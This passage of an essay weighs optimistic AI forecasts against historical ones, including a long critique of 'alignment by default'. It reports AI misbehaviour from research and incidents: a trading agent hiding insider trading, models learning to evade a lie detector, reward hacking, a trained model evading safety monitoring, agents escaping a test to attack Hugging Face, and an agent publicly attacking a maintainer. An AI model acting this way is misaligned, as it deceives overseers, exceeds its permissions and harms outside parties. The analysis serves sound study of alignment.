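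In a later post, the company argued that the gains will be widely shared because rich countries already redistribute income on a massive scale. Drago replies that governments do this partly because they depend on their citizens' work, and that many oil-rich states, which depend on it much less, share very little. Both sides are arguing about what future governments will do, so whether the gains are shared depends on political choices, even if automation doesn't.

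The founders also need a separate argument for going faster. According to Mowshowitz, they said on the podcast that they weren't sure whether speeding up AI would make good outcomes more or less likely. They suggested that perhaps we should care mostly about people alive today, many of whom will die before the cures arrive if progress is slow.

That is a harm of delay, but going too fast is also risky, and the essay doesn't compare the two. About 60 million people die each year. If full automation would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about six million deaths. But if the extra year of preparation reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by just 0.1 percentage points, it would save about eight million lives on average. Barnett doubts that a pause would reduce the risk much, and if he is right, the case for speed is stronger. Whether he is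 right depends on how hard it is to make AI safe and what people would do with the extra time, and we can't answer either question from the history of inventions.

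## Alignment by default: AI systems will turn out well-behaved

In the November 2025 essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso reviewed some of the evidence from AI systems and concluded that making AI safe is turning out to be fairly easy. He had worked on AI safety at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, so he knew the reasons for worry well. His argument relies more on experiments than other optimistic arguments about AI do, and he states it with more doubt. He begins by saying that he is "not fully convinced" and asks readers to attack his weak points.

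Garriga-Alonso claims only that AI systems increasingly do what their developers intend, which would settle much of the control premise. He thinks developers have come across a way of building AI that makes good behaviour easy to teach. His argument doesn't depend on intelligence making a mind moral, or on AI being incapable of having goals, as Andreessen's did.

He uses "by default" to mean the course that developers are already on, which includes a lot of safety work. He wants them to take the obvious precautions, and he thinks existing tools will "probably suffice". In a later exchange with Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, he wrote that the company's researchers should carry on, and that we would be in terrible shape if everyone quit. He assumes that people will keep working on the problem, so he isn't claiming that a good outcome is inevitable.

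He doesn't promise a good future either. He wants people to turn next to problems such as somebody using AI to rule forever, economic competition destroying what people value, and bioterrorism. A perfectly obedient AI could make the first more likely.

### From human writing to good behaviour

In the 2010s, many of the most impressive AI systems learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. A program can easily check who has won a game of Go, but nobody knew how to score an action for kindness or honesty. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, says that leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn human values.

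*Monday AI Radar 22*, a newsletter post, describes alignment by default as the idea that pre-training predisposes language models to understand and pursue human values. In pre-training, the first stage of training for today's language models, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. To predict how a novel or an advice column continues, it has to learn a good deal about what people consider kind, cruel or unfair.

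A model can understand values without pursuing them, and one trained on a vast range of human writing can also imitate con artists. Developers train the model further, for example by rewarding helpful and honest answers. Garriga-Alonso thinks a little of this training is enough, because the model already has a clear concept of good behaviour. He calls good behaviour an "attractor", a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. Anthropic's written constitution for its Claude models also relies on the model already having such concepts, since a principle such as "be harmless" can guide only a model that has a concept of harm.

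The last part of the argument extends this to more capable systems. Each aligned model helps people supervise the training of the next, only slightly smarter one. Garriga-Alonso has compared this to mathematical induction. If the first model is aligned, and every aligned model produces an aligned successor, then all of them are aligned.

In mathematics, the second condition has to hold every time. If each generation of AI instead passes on its alignment with probability p, and nobody repairs failures, the chance that n generations in a row stay aligned is pⁿ. If p is 99%, that is about 90% after ten generations and 60% after fifty. People can repair failures by noticing that a model behaves badly and retraining it, so the danger comes from failures that neither they nor the supervising model notice.

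### The trading test

One of the best-known demonstrations of an AI system deceiving people comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behaviour. Its researchers had a model play a trading agent at an imaginary company. The agent's colleagues told it they were counting on it, and one mentioned a merger that would become public within hours, while warning about insider trading. The agent bought shares on the tip anyway and then hid its reason.

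Garriga-Alonso thinks the agent was trying to please its colleagues, who seemed to want the trade without having to ask for it. In support, he reports that the rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% when the researchers changed the instructions to strongly discourage such behaviour, and rose to nearly 100% when the instructions strongly encouraged it.

This is good evidence that the model wasn't pursuing a secret goal of its own, because a secret goal wouldn't have vanished when the instructions changed. It is weaker evidence of good behaviour, because an honest employee shouldn't need to be told not to commit a crime, and somebody has to foresee a temptation before they can write an instruction against it. The near-100% result also means that the model would have followed a crooked employer's instructions just as reliably. And "nearly 0%" may not be low enough for a system that millions of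 people use. An agent that makes a million decisions a day with an error rate of 0.1% makes a thousand errors a day.

(In a footnote, Garriga-Alonso argued that insider trading isn't immoral anyway. He later called the footnote naive, and added that the rest of the essay might be too.)

### Training against a lie detector

Garriga-Alonso's second piece of evidence is a study from FAR.AI. He says the researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its lies from 25% to 5%. He was amazed that the detector kept working throughout training and wrote, "Surely it can’t be this easy?!"

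*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) mainly finds that training with lie detectors can produce either an honest model or one that lies without getting caught. The study doesn't suggest that alignment is easy, and its main text doesn't report a fall from 25% to 5%.

Cundy and Gleave used about 65,000 invented conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, a company's finance chief asks the AI system behind an app whether anything unusual has happened lately. According to its notes, the system recommended unsuitable material to children, but in the deceptive answer it denies that anything went wrong. The lie detector looked for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Simulated raters used it to score the answers, giving 2 points for a lie the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it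 caught. This scoring reflects a real problem, because raters who are easy to fool often do prefer a pleasant lie.

If the detector catches a share d of all lies, the average score for a lie told at random is

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

This is higher than the 1 point for honesty only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. So we might expect a detector that catches more than half of them to make honesty pay. The results were very different:

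| How the model learned | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| By trying out its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| By trying out its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| From fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

With the weaker detector, the model tried many answers, learned which kinds of lies the detector missed, and told those. A model that learned only from fixed pairs of answers had little chance to experiment and stayed fairly honest.

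In the models that tried out their own answers, deception also rose suddenly, jumping to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. A developer might test a detector on familiar subjects, where it catches 90% of lies, and then use it on new ones, where it catches only 70%. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies on the relevant material, a strong penalty for straying from an honest starting model, and a second monitor that is not used in training.

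Garriga-Alonso can fairly say the study makes honesty look achievable, even where raters reward lies. But the study used a small model that its developers had already trained to be honest, and Cundy and Gleave don't know whether the results would hold for much larger models. Lie detectors become more accurate as models grow, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn to evade the detectors.

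### Is cheating in decline?

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. For instance, a programming model might make software pass its tests by writing code that recognizes the tests. Garriga-Alonso had expected much more reward hacking than he has seen, and he says that nearly every new model does it less. He also thinks that a model "knows" when it is cheating and will say so if asked.

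According to Garriga-Alonso, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training also misbehaved in other ways, but did so less if their instructions had said that cheating was acceptable. He infers that cheating leads to other misbehavior by causing the model to see itself as bad.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this and confirmed both results. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those that had permission to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to. That supports him, because it means developers have a simple remedy. But the researchers also tried to break the link between cheating and misalignment by training a model on documents saying that cheating was compatible with good behaviour. The model came to profess this view, even in debates and under hostile questioning, but the link remained. A model's stated beliefs may therefore be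 a poor guide to how training will change its behaviour, which is a problem for an argument that relies so much on what models say.

It is also unclear how quickly cheating is declining. One reader answered the essay with a figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report released with the model. When the task was impossible, the model cheated 35% of the time, even though its instructions told it to say so if a task couldn't be done. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that AI agents still often cheat, sometimes while citing the instruction not to, and that the cheating has become more complicated. Cheating could become more complicated even as it becomes rarer, especially if people are giving the models harder work. MIRI has warned about superintelligence for decades, so it has a view to defend, as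 Garriga-Alonso does.

MIRI cites research with a finding that supports both sides. In 72% of cheating episodes, the model gave an explicit rationale in its chain of thought, the notes that many models write as they work through a problem. People can catch this kind of cheating by reading the notes. But the models often described the cheating as a legitimate solution, which is not what we would expect from a model that knew it was doing wrong.

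Smaller failures of honesty are common too. Another reader showed Garriga-Alonso a conversation in which ChatGPT had invented quotations from a scanned document it couldn't read. He tried the same request, got a milder version of the problem, and conceded that it changed his view a little. *Monday AI Radar 22* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks such everyday misalignment could become catastrophic if developers don't fix it.

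### Stronger models and longer training

Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't yet superhuman. People can check a model's answer to a school mathematics problem by reading it, but not a design that no human engineer understands. Hubinger and Greenblatt also expect the hardest problems to appear when models become smarter than the people who check them.

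Garriga-Alonso replies that current models aren't clever enough to hide any schemes either. They were trained on countless stories about AI seizing power, and they write down all kinds of thoughts as they work, yet he says nobody has seen them plan to take over the world. He thinks some sign should have appeared by now if they wanted to.

The absence of plans to seize power is reassuring about current models, but it is weaker evidence about models for which such a plan might work. Many people would like to be king, but few of them spend the working day plotting a coup, because it would be a waste of time. An AI system that can't yet run a small business would likewise gain little from planning to run the world, even if it wanted power.

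Greater ability doesn't seem to bring safety by itself, either. Garriga-Alonso cites FAR.AI research on how easily people can trick models into breaking their rules. Without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently harder to trick, although they learned more from each safety training example. He calls the overall result "basically a wash".

Training could also change what models aim for. Developers increasingly let models attempt long tasks and reward them for the result. Suppose an agent spends a week on a project and succeeds partly because it acquired extra money, computing power or passwords. The reward strengthens whatever led to success, including the tendency to acquire these resources. Enough of this training might gradually undo the effects of pre-training models on human writing.

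*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. But it behaved well in tests where nothing was obviously grading it. Because the researchers deliberately chose faulty tasks, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. It does show that a model can pass one kind of alignment test and badly fail another.

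Garriga-Alonso now takes this worry seriously. On his page for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, he writes that alignment is solved for models "in the current paradigm". But he says the best reasons for doubt concern future models trained heavily on results, and he lists as unsolved the problem of keeping a model aligned while it continues to learn. His claim here is much narrower than the title of his essay. The page is undated, so it is unclear whether the events of 2026 influenced him.

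### Can aligned models align their successors?

*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* is more cautious in its optimism. Its writer trusts current models mainly because they are too weak to seize power, and thinks the first AI to transform the economy could still be "really dumb" in many ways. People could use that AI to work out how to align its more powerful successors. The writer concludes that automated alignment research looks viable and important, but explicitly rejects the conclusion that alignment will be solved by default.

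There is some good evidence for this approach. In research that Anthropic published on its Alignment Science blog, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. Their best method for reducing deception worked better than ideas from experienced human researchers and stayed effective on a model 4.5 times as large. Garriga-Alonso's induction depends on steps of this kind. But the agents worked on failures that people had already identified and could measure, and Anthropic was reporting on its own models.

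Hubinger mainly fears a model that is misaligned without anyone knowing it. Such a model wouldn't need to seize power itself. If people asked it to help train the next model, it could quietly pass on its goals and rely on a more capable successor to pursue them. Using each model to supervise the next, which was supposed to preserve alignment, would then preserve misalignment instead.

Leike is more hopeful because AI has improved step by step, which lets researchers adjust their safeguards with each new model. But Transformer quotes him as saying, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved." David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going "really,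 really badly" at 25%.

Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Transformer reports that he has written that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If so, the word "default" is misleading, because there is no single outcome to expect when people stop paying attention to AI.

### The incidents of 2026

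In September 2026, a reader commented under Garriga-Alonso's essay that it had not aged well. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack on their own. Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part.

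Platformer first reported that the agents were after the answers to the test, but METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how it was scored. In either case they were trying to do well at the task, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI system pursuing success in ways that nobody intended. The incident therefore counts against Garriga-Alonso's observation that smarter models "just get better at following developer intent", but it doesn't show that the agents sought power for its own sake.

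Haldar argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that the break-in was more a systems problem than an alignment problem. Better barriers around the test might well have prevented it. But barriers matter so much only when we can't rely on the AI inside them, so this explanation offers alignment optimists little comfort.

The political writer Richard Hanania makes a stronger defence in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026). He says the reaction to the attack is like crash-testing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes, then concluding from the damage to the dummies that cars are deadly. Developers do test models under harsher conditions than ordinary use in order to find faults. But the comparison fails because a crash test harms only dummies, while these agents attacked a real company that had not agreed to take part.

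Anthropic's models have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic (2026) searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and in July it disclosed three such incidents. The rate is low, about one incident per 47,000 transcripts, but a million such runs would still produce about 21.

The Hugging Face attack shows why such a rate can mislead. More than half of the agents involved joined in. Agents that run on the same model have the same weaknesses, and these agents could also influence one another through their messages, so if one goes wrong, many others may go wrong at the same time.

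Both investigations also exposed problems with using AI to supervise AI. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search its transcripts, and they missed a set from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to MINT Research, the AI agents that helped to analyse the evidence repeatedly left things out, made errors and expressed too much confidence. These look like ordinary mistakes and don't suggest that the models were protecting one another, but such mistakes can still leave a break-in undetected.

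Agents have also misbehaved outside tests. Anthropic's summer 2026 research on agentic misalignment describes how a volunteer maintainer of free software rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic also looked for serious misbehaviour in simulations with at least 14 models from six companies, including its own. Such simulations can show what models can do, but not how often they do it in normal use.

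Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model doesn't reliably stay within the limits people have set for it, and the developer cancels the release. That would count against the view that each new model follows its developers' intentions better than the last. It would be more encouraging for Leike's approach of fixing problems one model at a time, since the developer would have found the fault before the public used the model. But the developer would have to give up a product launch while its rivals kept releasing new models, and nothing about the technology would force it to do so.

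## Trade and peace, the internet and democracy

It is too early to judge most forecasts about advanced AI, but some older predictions of the same kind can be judged. Before the First World War, many people thought trade and finance had tied the great powers together too closely for them to fight. In the 1990s, many thought the internet would bring freedom to countries ruled by dictators. In both cases, people expected a new kind of connection to produce a good political result.

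### Norman Angell's argument

The best-known book about trade and peace, *The Great Illusion* by the English journalist Norman Angell (1909), attacked the assumption that a country gets richer by defeating and ruling others. Angell thought that pacifists accepted this assumption as readily as militarists did. Most pacifists of his day argued that conquest was wrong, as theft is, without disputing that it was profitable.

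Angell argued that conquest was not profitable. He said that much of a modern country's wealth consists of credit and contracts, which depend on people trusting each other to pay. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the collapse that followed would also ruin many German merchants, because they relied on English credit. If the invaders respected property to avoid a collapse, the wealth would stay with its owners. Angell wrote that when Germany annexed Alsace, no individual German gained a single mark's worth of property there. By his reasoning, Germans gained no more from the annexation than Londoners would if London annexed Hertfordshire.

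He also compared the prices of government bonds. A Belgian bond that paid 3 a year sold for 96, while a German bond that paid the same sold for 82. Investors therefore accepted a return of about 3.1% from Belgium but wanted 3.7% from Germany. The returns were 3.4% for Norway and 4.3% for Russia. Lenders usually accept a lower return from a borrower they trust more, so military power didn't seem to improve a country's credit. But Belgium could keep a small army partly because stronger countries had promised to protect its neutrality, so the comparison doesn't show that armies were useless.

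### From "war doesn't pay" to "war won't come"

Angell made a conditional forecast rather than a prediction of peace. He wrote in 1913 that his argument was "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", and that ending the arms race depended on people in general realizing this. In a letter that March, he said he considered war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely", according to *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion* (Wyne, 2014).

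Many readers still took Angell to mean that war wouldn't happen. When war broke out in the Balkans in 1912, critics treated it as proof that he was wrong. Angell (1912), in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*, quoted one who scoffed at people who said that the danger of war "has become an illusion". In May 1915 the *New York Times* claimed that he had tried to prove war impossible. Angell replied that wars had been raging while he wrote, so a book arguing that would have been "silly rubbish". The historian Barbara Tuchman repeated the misreading in *The Guns of August* (1962), where she summarized him as showing that war had become unprofitable and that no nation would therefore be foolish enough to start one.

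A reader can get from "war doesn't pay" to "war won't come" only by assuming that governments know war doesn't pay and that they do only what pays. Angell filled chapters with evidence against the first assumption, quoting confident claims from politicians, admirals and newspapers that conquest brought wealth. But a reader who found his case convincing could easily assume that everyone else soon would.

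Angell was partly to blame for the misunderstanding. His biographer, Martin Ceadel, thinks his "loose and alarmist language" encouraged it. And according to the writer Jacob Heilbrunn, whom Wyne cites, Angell said in 1914 that there would never be another war between European powers. If he did, he contradicted his letter from the year before.

Another critic, whom Angell quotes in his book on the Balkan War, complained that the theory let people "sleep quietly" and suited countries that had grown rich. This amounts to an accusation of wishful thinking, but it applies better to the people who misread Angell than to Angell himself. He warned that Europeans would go on preparing for a pointless war unless they changed their minds.

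### What 1914 refuted

The First World War refuted the forecast that close economic ties would keep the great powers from fighting. Britain was Germany's biggest export market in 1913, but the two countries went to war in August 1914. The war also proved wrong anyone who expected a financial panic to stop the fighting. The London Stock Exchange closed for five months, but governments still paid for more than four years of war.

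The First World War didn't refute Angell's claim that war would be futile, since Britain won but ended the war with more than ten times its previous national debt. The Second World War is better evidence against his economics, because Germany extracted enormous sums from occupied France. The political scientist Peter Liberman concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless conquerors can profit from modern industrial economies. If he is right, Angell's argument holds for a conqueror who respects property but is much weaker for one willing to rule by terror.

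The premise that failed in 1914 was that people act on their material interest. Angell knew that they often don't. He mocked the idea of "national honor", saying that a foolish cartoon could set a country clamouring for war in its name. Leaders' interests can also differ from their country's. A war that makes a nation poorer may still save an unpopular government or make a general famous.

Fear can also lead a government to start a war it expects to lose money on. Suppose a government thinks a war now would cost 100, and a war in five years, after its rival has rearmed, would cost 300. If it puts the chance of the later war above one in three, it expects to lose less by attacking now. Some German generals reasoned like this about Russia in 1914. They were comparing a war now with a worse one later, whereas Angell had compared war with peace. His remedy was to persuade both sides that aggression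 doesn't pay, which would remove the reason for fear. For that to work, each side also has to believe that the other has been persuaded.

### Trade and conflict since Angell

Political scientists have since tested whether trade makes war less likely, usually by comparing pairs of countries year by year to see whether those that traded more had fewer military disputes. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that they did between 1950 and 1985. They measured trade between two countries as a share of each one's economy and used the smaller share, because the country that depends less on the trade has less reason to avoid a dispute. If the trade is 10% of one economy and 1% of the other, they would use the 1%.

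Katherine Barbieri had reached the opposite conclusion in 1996. In data for 1870 to 1938, she found that pairs of countries with extensive economic ties were more likely to have disputes. She studied an earlier period and measured trade differently, as a share of each country's total trade. A country that trades very little can still do much of that trade with one neighbour, so the two look closely tied by her measure but barely connected by Oneal and Russett's.

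Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because companies may avoid doing business with a likely enemy. A 2004 study by Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny allowed for influence in both directions and found that conflict reduced trade but trade didn't reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett answered in 2010 that trade did promote peace once the model properly accounted for countries' sizes and the distances between them.

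Researchers also disagree about which countries to compare. In *Dirty Pool* (2001), Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times, and the peaceful effect of trade disappeared. Oneal and Russett objected that this method discards every pair that never had a dispute. Most pairs never had one, including the peaceful trading partners that the theory is about.

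World trade might have mixed effects on peace. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008) that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with other countries. A country with many other suppliers and customers loses less by fighting one of them.

Scholars disagree about 1914 too. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argued in 2012 that it was a poor test of whether economic interdependence prevents war, because the crisis began among the less interdependent powers of eastern Europe and alliances then drew in the others. The theory that trade discourages war between two partners may therefore survive, but trade still didn't keep Britain out of a war with Germany. Overall, trade probably makes war somewhat less likely between many pairs of countries, which is valuable but far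 from a guarantee of peace.

### The internet and the spread of freedom

In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the online civil liberties group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He told governments that they had no means of enforcement that internet users needed to fear. He wrote that China, Russia, the United States and others were putting up guard posts against "the virus of liberty", but that these would soon stop working because digital media would be everywhere.

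Four years later US President Bill Clinton made a similar argument to persuade Congress to give China permanent normal trading status as it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) drew laughter when he wished China luck in controlling the internet and compared the effort to trying "to nail Jell-O to the wall".

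In the rest of the speech, he explained how he thought freedom would spread. Most Chinese people had once depended on the state for their jobs, homes, schools and clinics, which gave the Communist Party power over them. Foreign competition would shrink the state companies and take away much of that power. People who could start businesses and realize their ambitions would then "demand a greater say". The number of internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and cheaper equipment would connect many more people. China's leaders couldn't easily refuse all this, because they couldn't build a modern economy without foreign investment. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma, because a ruler who keeps the country disconnected to make it easier to control also keeps it poor.

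Clinton said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". In the next sentence he admitted that China's entry into the WTO didn't guarantee political reform. A week earlier, according to *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had asked whether anyone knew what China would be like in 20 years and answered, "Of course we don't." People remembered the phrase without the hedges, as they did with Strauss's promise of cheap electricity.

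One of Clinton's own examples could have made him more doubtful. Shenyang couldn't afford the bonuses that Beijing had promised the city's people, and after a large protest the local government let some of them vote. The party still chose the candidates. An official explained that the party was allowing the vote to "improve social control". Clinton predicted that the official would find he couldn't put the "genie of freedom" back in the bottle. But the official had described a government giving up a little power to keep the rest.

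Clinton also called China's leaders "very intelligent people" who knew exactly what they were doing. He meant this as a reason to support their decision to open the economy, but it was also a reason to expect them to look for a way to get the internet's economic benefits without its political risks.

### What governments did

China blocked many foreign websites and made domestic companies police their own users, while online business boomed. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that China has required people to register for internet services under their real names since at least 2012. In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government alone and concentrated on posts that might bring people together to act. The government could then learn what people were angry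 about while making it harder for them to organize.

Other governments have more recently tried to escape the dictator's dilemma by giving some people more internet access than others. Iran shut down almost all access for 20 days in January 2026, during mass protests, and cut most people off again for about 88 days from February, when the United States and Israel attacked. By May, Iranians could buy "Internet Pro" packages that reached the outside world, at five times the usual price and with government surveillance, which let a favoured minority stay connected while everyone else was cut off.

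Russia drew up a list of approved services, including state media and a state-owned messaging app, that internet providers should keep available during shutdowns. But during shutdowns in May 2026, people reported that even approved sites were unavailable.

Users adapt too, often by getting around censorship with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide what they are connecting to. Governments then try to block the VPNs. TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption* (2025) reports that 21 of 72 governments had tried to block VPNs or similar tools in the previous five years. Censorship doesn't always succeed. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh cut off the internet during the 2024 uprising and fell anyway. Since then, Bangladesh has improved more than any other country in two successive editions of Freedom on the Net, the annual survey that Vesteinsson's report introduces.

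Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, publishes the survey and scores each country out of 100. In the year to May 2026, by its measure, global internet freedom fell for the 16th year in a row. Conditions got worse in 16 of the 38 countries it assessed and better in eight. Freedom House's *Persistent Authoritarian Repression and Backsliding in Democracies* (2025) reports that 27 countries got worse and 17 got better in 2025, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the organization has since paused its coverage of 34 countries. Estonia scored highest, with 91, and China, Iran and Myanmar scored lowest, with 9 each, according to Bianet's *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* (2026). Only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries rated "Free", according to Prothom Alo's *ইন্টারনেট স্বাধীনতায় বাংলাদেশের উন্নতি,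 গণমাধ্যম নিয়ে উদ্বেগ* (2026), although about 29% live in countries that the survey didn't assess.

Offline freedom has declined as well. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) says 21% of people live in countries rated Free, compared with 46% two decades ago. Much of that drop occurred because Freedom House downgraded India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, to "Partly Free" in 2021. The decline is strong evidence against the forecast that the internet would make the world freer, but it doesn't show that the internet made the world less free. Military coups, for example, contributed to the decline in 2025.

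### What digital media do to citizens

The largest review of this question covered 496 articles. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, recorded whether each study linked digital media to something that helps democracy or something that harms it. Their main findings were mixed:

| Outcome | Usual finding with more use of digital media | Exceptions and gaps |
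|---|---|---|
| Political participation | Increases | No causal studies from authoritarian regimes in Africa or the Middle East |
| Political knowledge | Increases | Some people stop looking for news because they expect it to find them |
| Trust in institutions | Falls | Some surveys in central and eastern Europe found more trust in democracy |
| Polarization | Increases | In one experiment, reading news from the other side on Facebook reduced hostility |
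| Support for populists | Increases | In Malaysia, it reduced support for an authoritarian populist government |

The benefits appeared mostly in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the harms mostly in Europe and the United States. Barlow and Clinton were therefore partly right about how the internet affects people, since it often helps them learn about politics and take part in it, especially where democracy is new.

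Only 24 of the articles could show cause and effect. In the others, people who were already angry with the government might have spent more time online. Evidence for the benefits also looked weaker in studies that shared their data, which had 19 beneficial findings and 14 harmful ones, compared with 103 and 33 in studies that didn't. A replication with newer studies, Xia, Ye and Debnath's *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"*, screened 2,567 papers, included 110 and found only minor coding errors in the original. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* reports that the replication confirmed both the benefits and the harms. But the replication used the same method as the original, so it has the same difficulty showing cause and effect.

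Lower trust isn't always bad for democracy, since people under a dictatorship may have good reason to distrust their government. The causal studies from authoritarian countries in Asia found that unrestricted internet access reduced trust in the political system, much as Clinton would have hoped. The governments' obvious response was to restrict access.

Access isn't enough by itself, either. In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past the censors. The tools alone didn't lead the students to read politically sensitive news. But when the researchers temporarily encouraged them to read it, many continued afterward, and their political views changed. A government can therefore keep many people from looking for forbidden news by making it slightly inconvenient to reach, even if determined readers can always get through.

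Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues deliberately left institutions and the behaviour of political elites out of their review, so it can't show how rulers respond to a more informed public. Barlow and Clinton overlooked that response in their forecasts. They were better at predicting how citizens would use the internet than how governments would, and they wrongly assumed that opponents wouldn't adapt.

### AI forecasts that share these premises

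Andreessen expects AI advisers to reduce deaths in war, but that depends on leaders acting in their country's material interest once they know what it is. Angell's book had been published in twelve countries by 1913, including Germany, Russia, France and Britain, and those four went to war anyway. AI might give better advice than Angell's, tailored to each decision, but a leader who wants glory or fears an attack can still ignore it.

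The argument that AI companies will be careful because a disaster would ruin them relies on the same premise, that people act on their material interests. But a company that fears a more reckless rival is in much the same position as the frightened government. Mechanize's forecast that countries will automate because it is so profitable also relies on this premise.

The premise is more likely to hold in ordinary markets. A company that keeps ignoring its profits usually goes out of business, while a government can ignore the national interest for decades. So the mistake Angell's readers made is little reason to doubt Andreessen's claim that competition pushes prices down, though that claim has other weaknesses.

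People who predict that AI will free citizens from oppressive governments repeat the internet optimists' mistake if they consider only how citizens will use it. An AI assistant could help a dissident write leaflets in ten languages, but the police could use a similar system to read everyone's messages, which would once have taken an impossible number of officers. Kurzweil's hope that defensive technologies will protect us has a similar weakness, because an attacker can study a defence and look for a way around it.

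Adaptation can happen even without an opponent who plans it. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, some models learned during training to tell the kinds of lies that the lie detector missed. If developers use a safety test's results in training, anyone who expects the test to keep working has to consider what the models will learn from it.

Many other forecasts need neither premise. The price of computing can fall without anyone becoming wiser, and nobody gains much by stopping it. AI may also help scientists work out the shapes of proteins, which don't adapt to prevent this. Bacteria do evolve resistance to drugs, but they can't plan ahead for a new antibiotic. The claim that a superintelligence would discover morality and obey it doesn't depend on human interests or opponents either, so the outbreak of war in 1914 and China's Great Firewall aren't evidence for or against it.

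Pessimists can also forget that people adapt. Someone who extrapolated from Bangladesh's record of internet shutdowns in 2023 would have missed the uprising and the reforms that followed. Carlsmith expects serious AI failures to trigger corrections, and a forecast of AI disaster that leaves them out has the same flaw.

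## Julian Simon's bet: a confident optimist who won

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, was one of the best-known pessimists who underestimated how people would adapt. He opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over", and wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The economist Julian Simon thought that people would solve such problems, and in 1980 he got Ehrlich to bet on metal prices. Simon won, and his victory is probably the best historical case for confident optimism.

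### The famines that Ehrlich predicted

Ehrlich claimed that disaster was inevitable, saying nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The rate instead fell from 12 deaths per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). Life expectancy rose from 57 to 73 years, even though the population more than doubled.

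Famines struck Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia in the 1970s, but the decade's famines killed an estimated few million people, not hundreds of millions. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions, and no famine since has been nearly as deadly.

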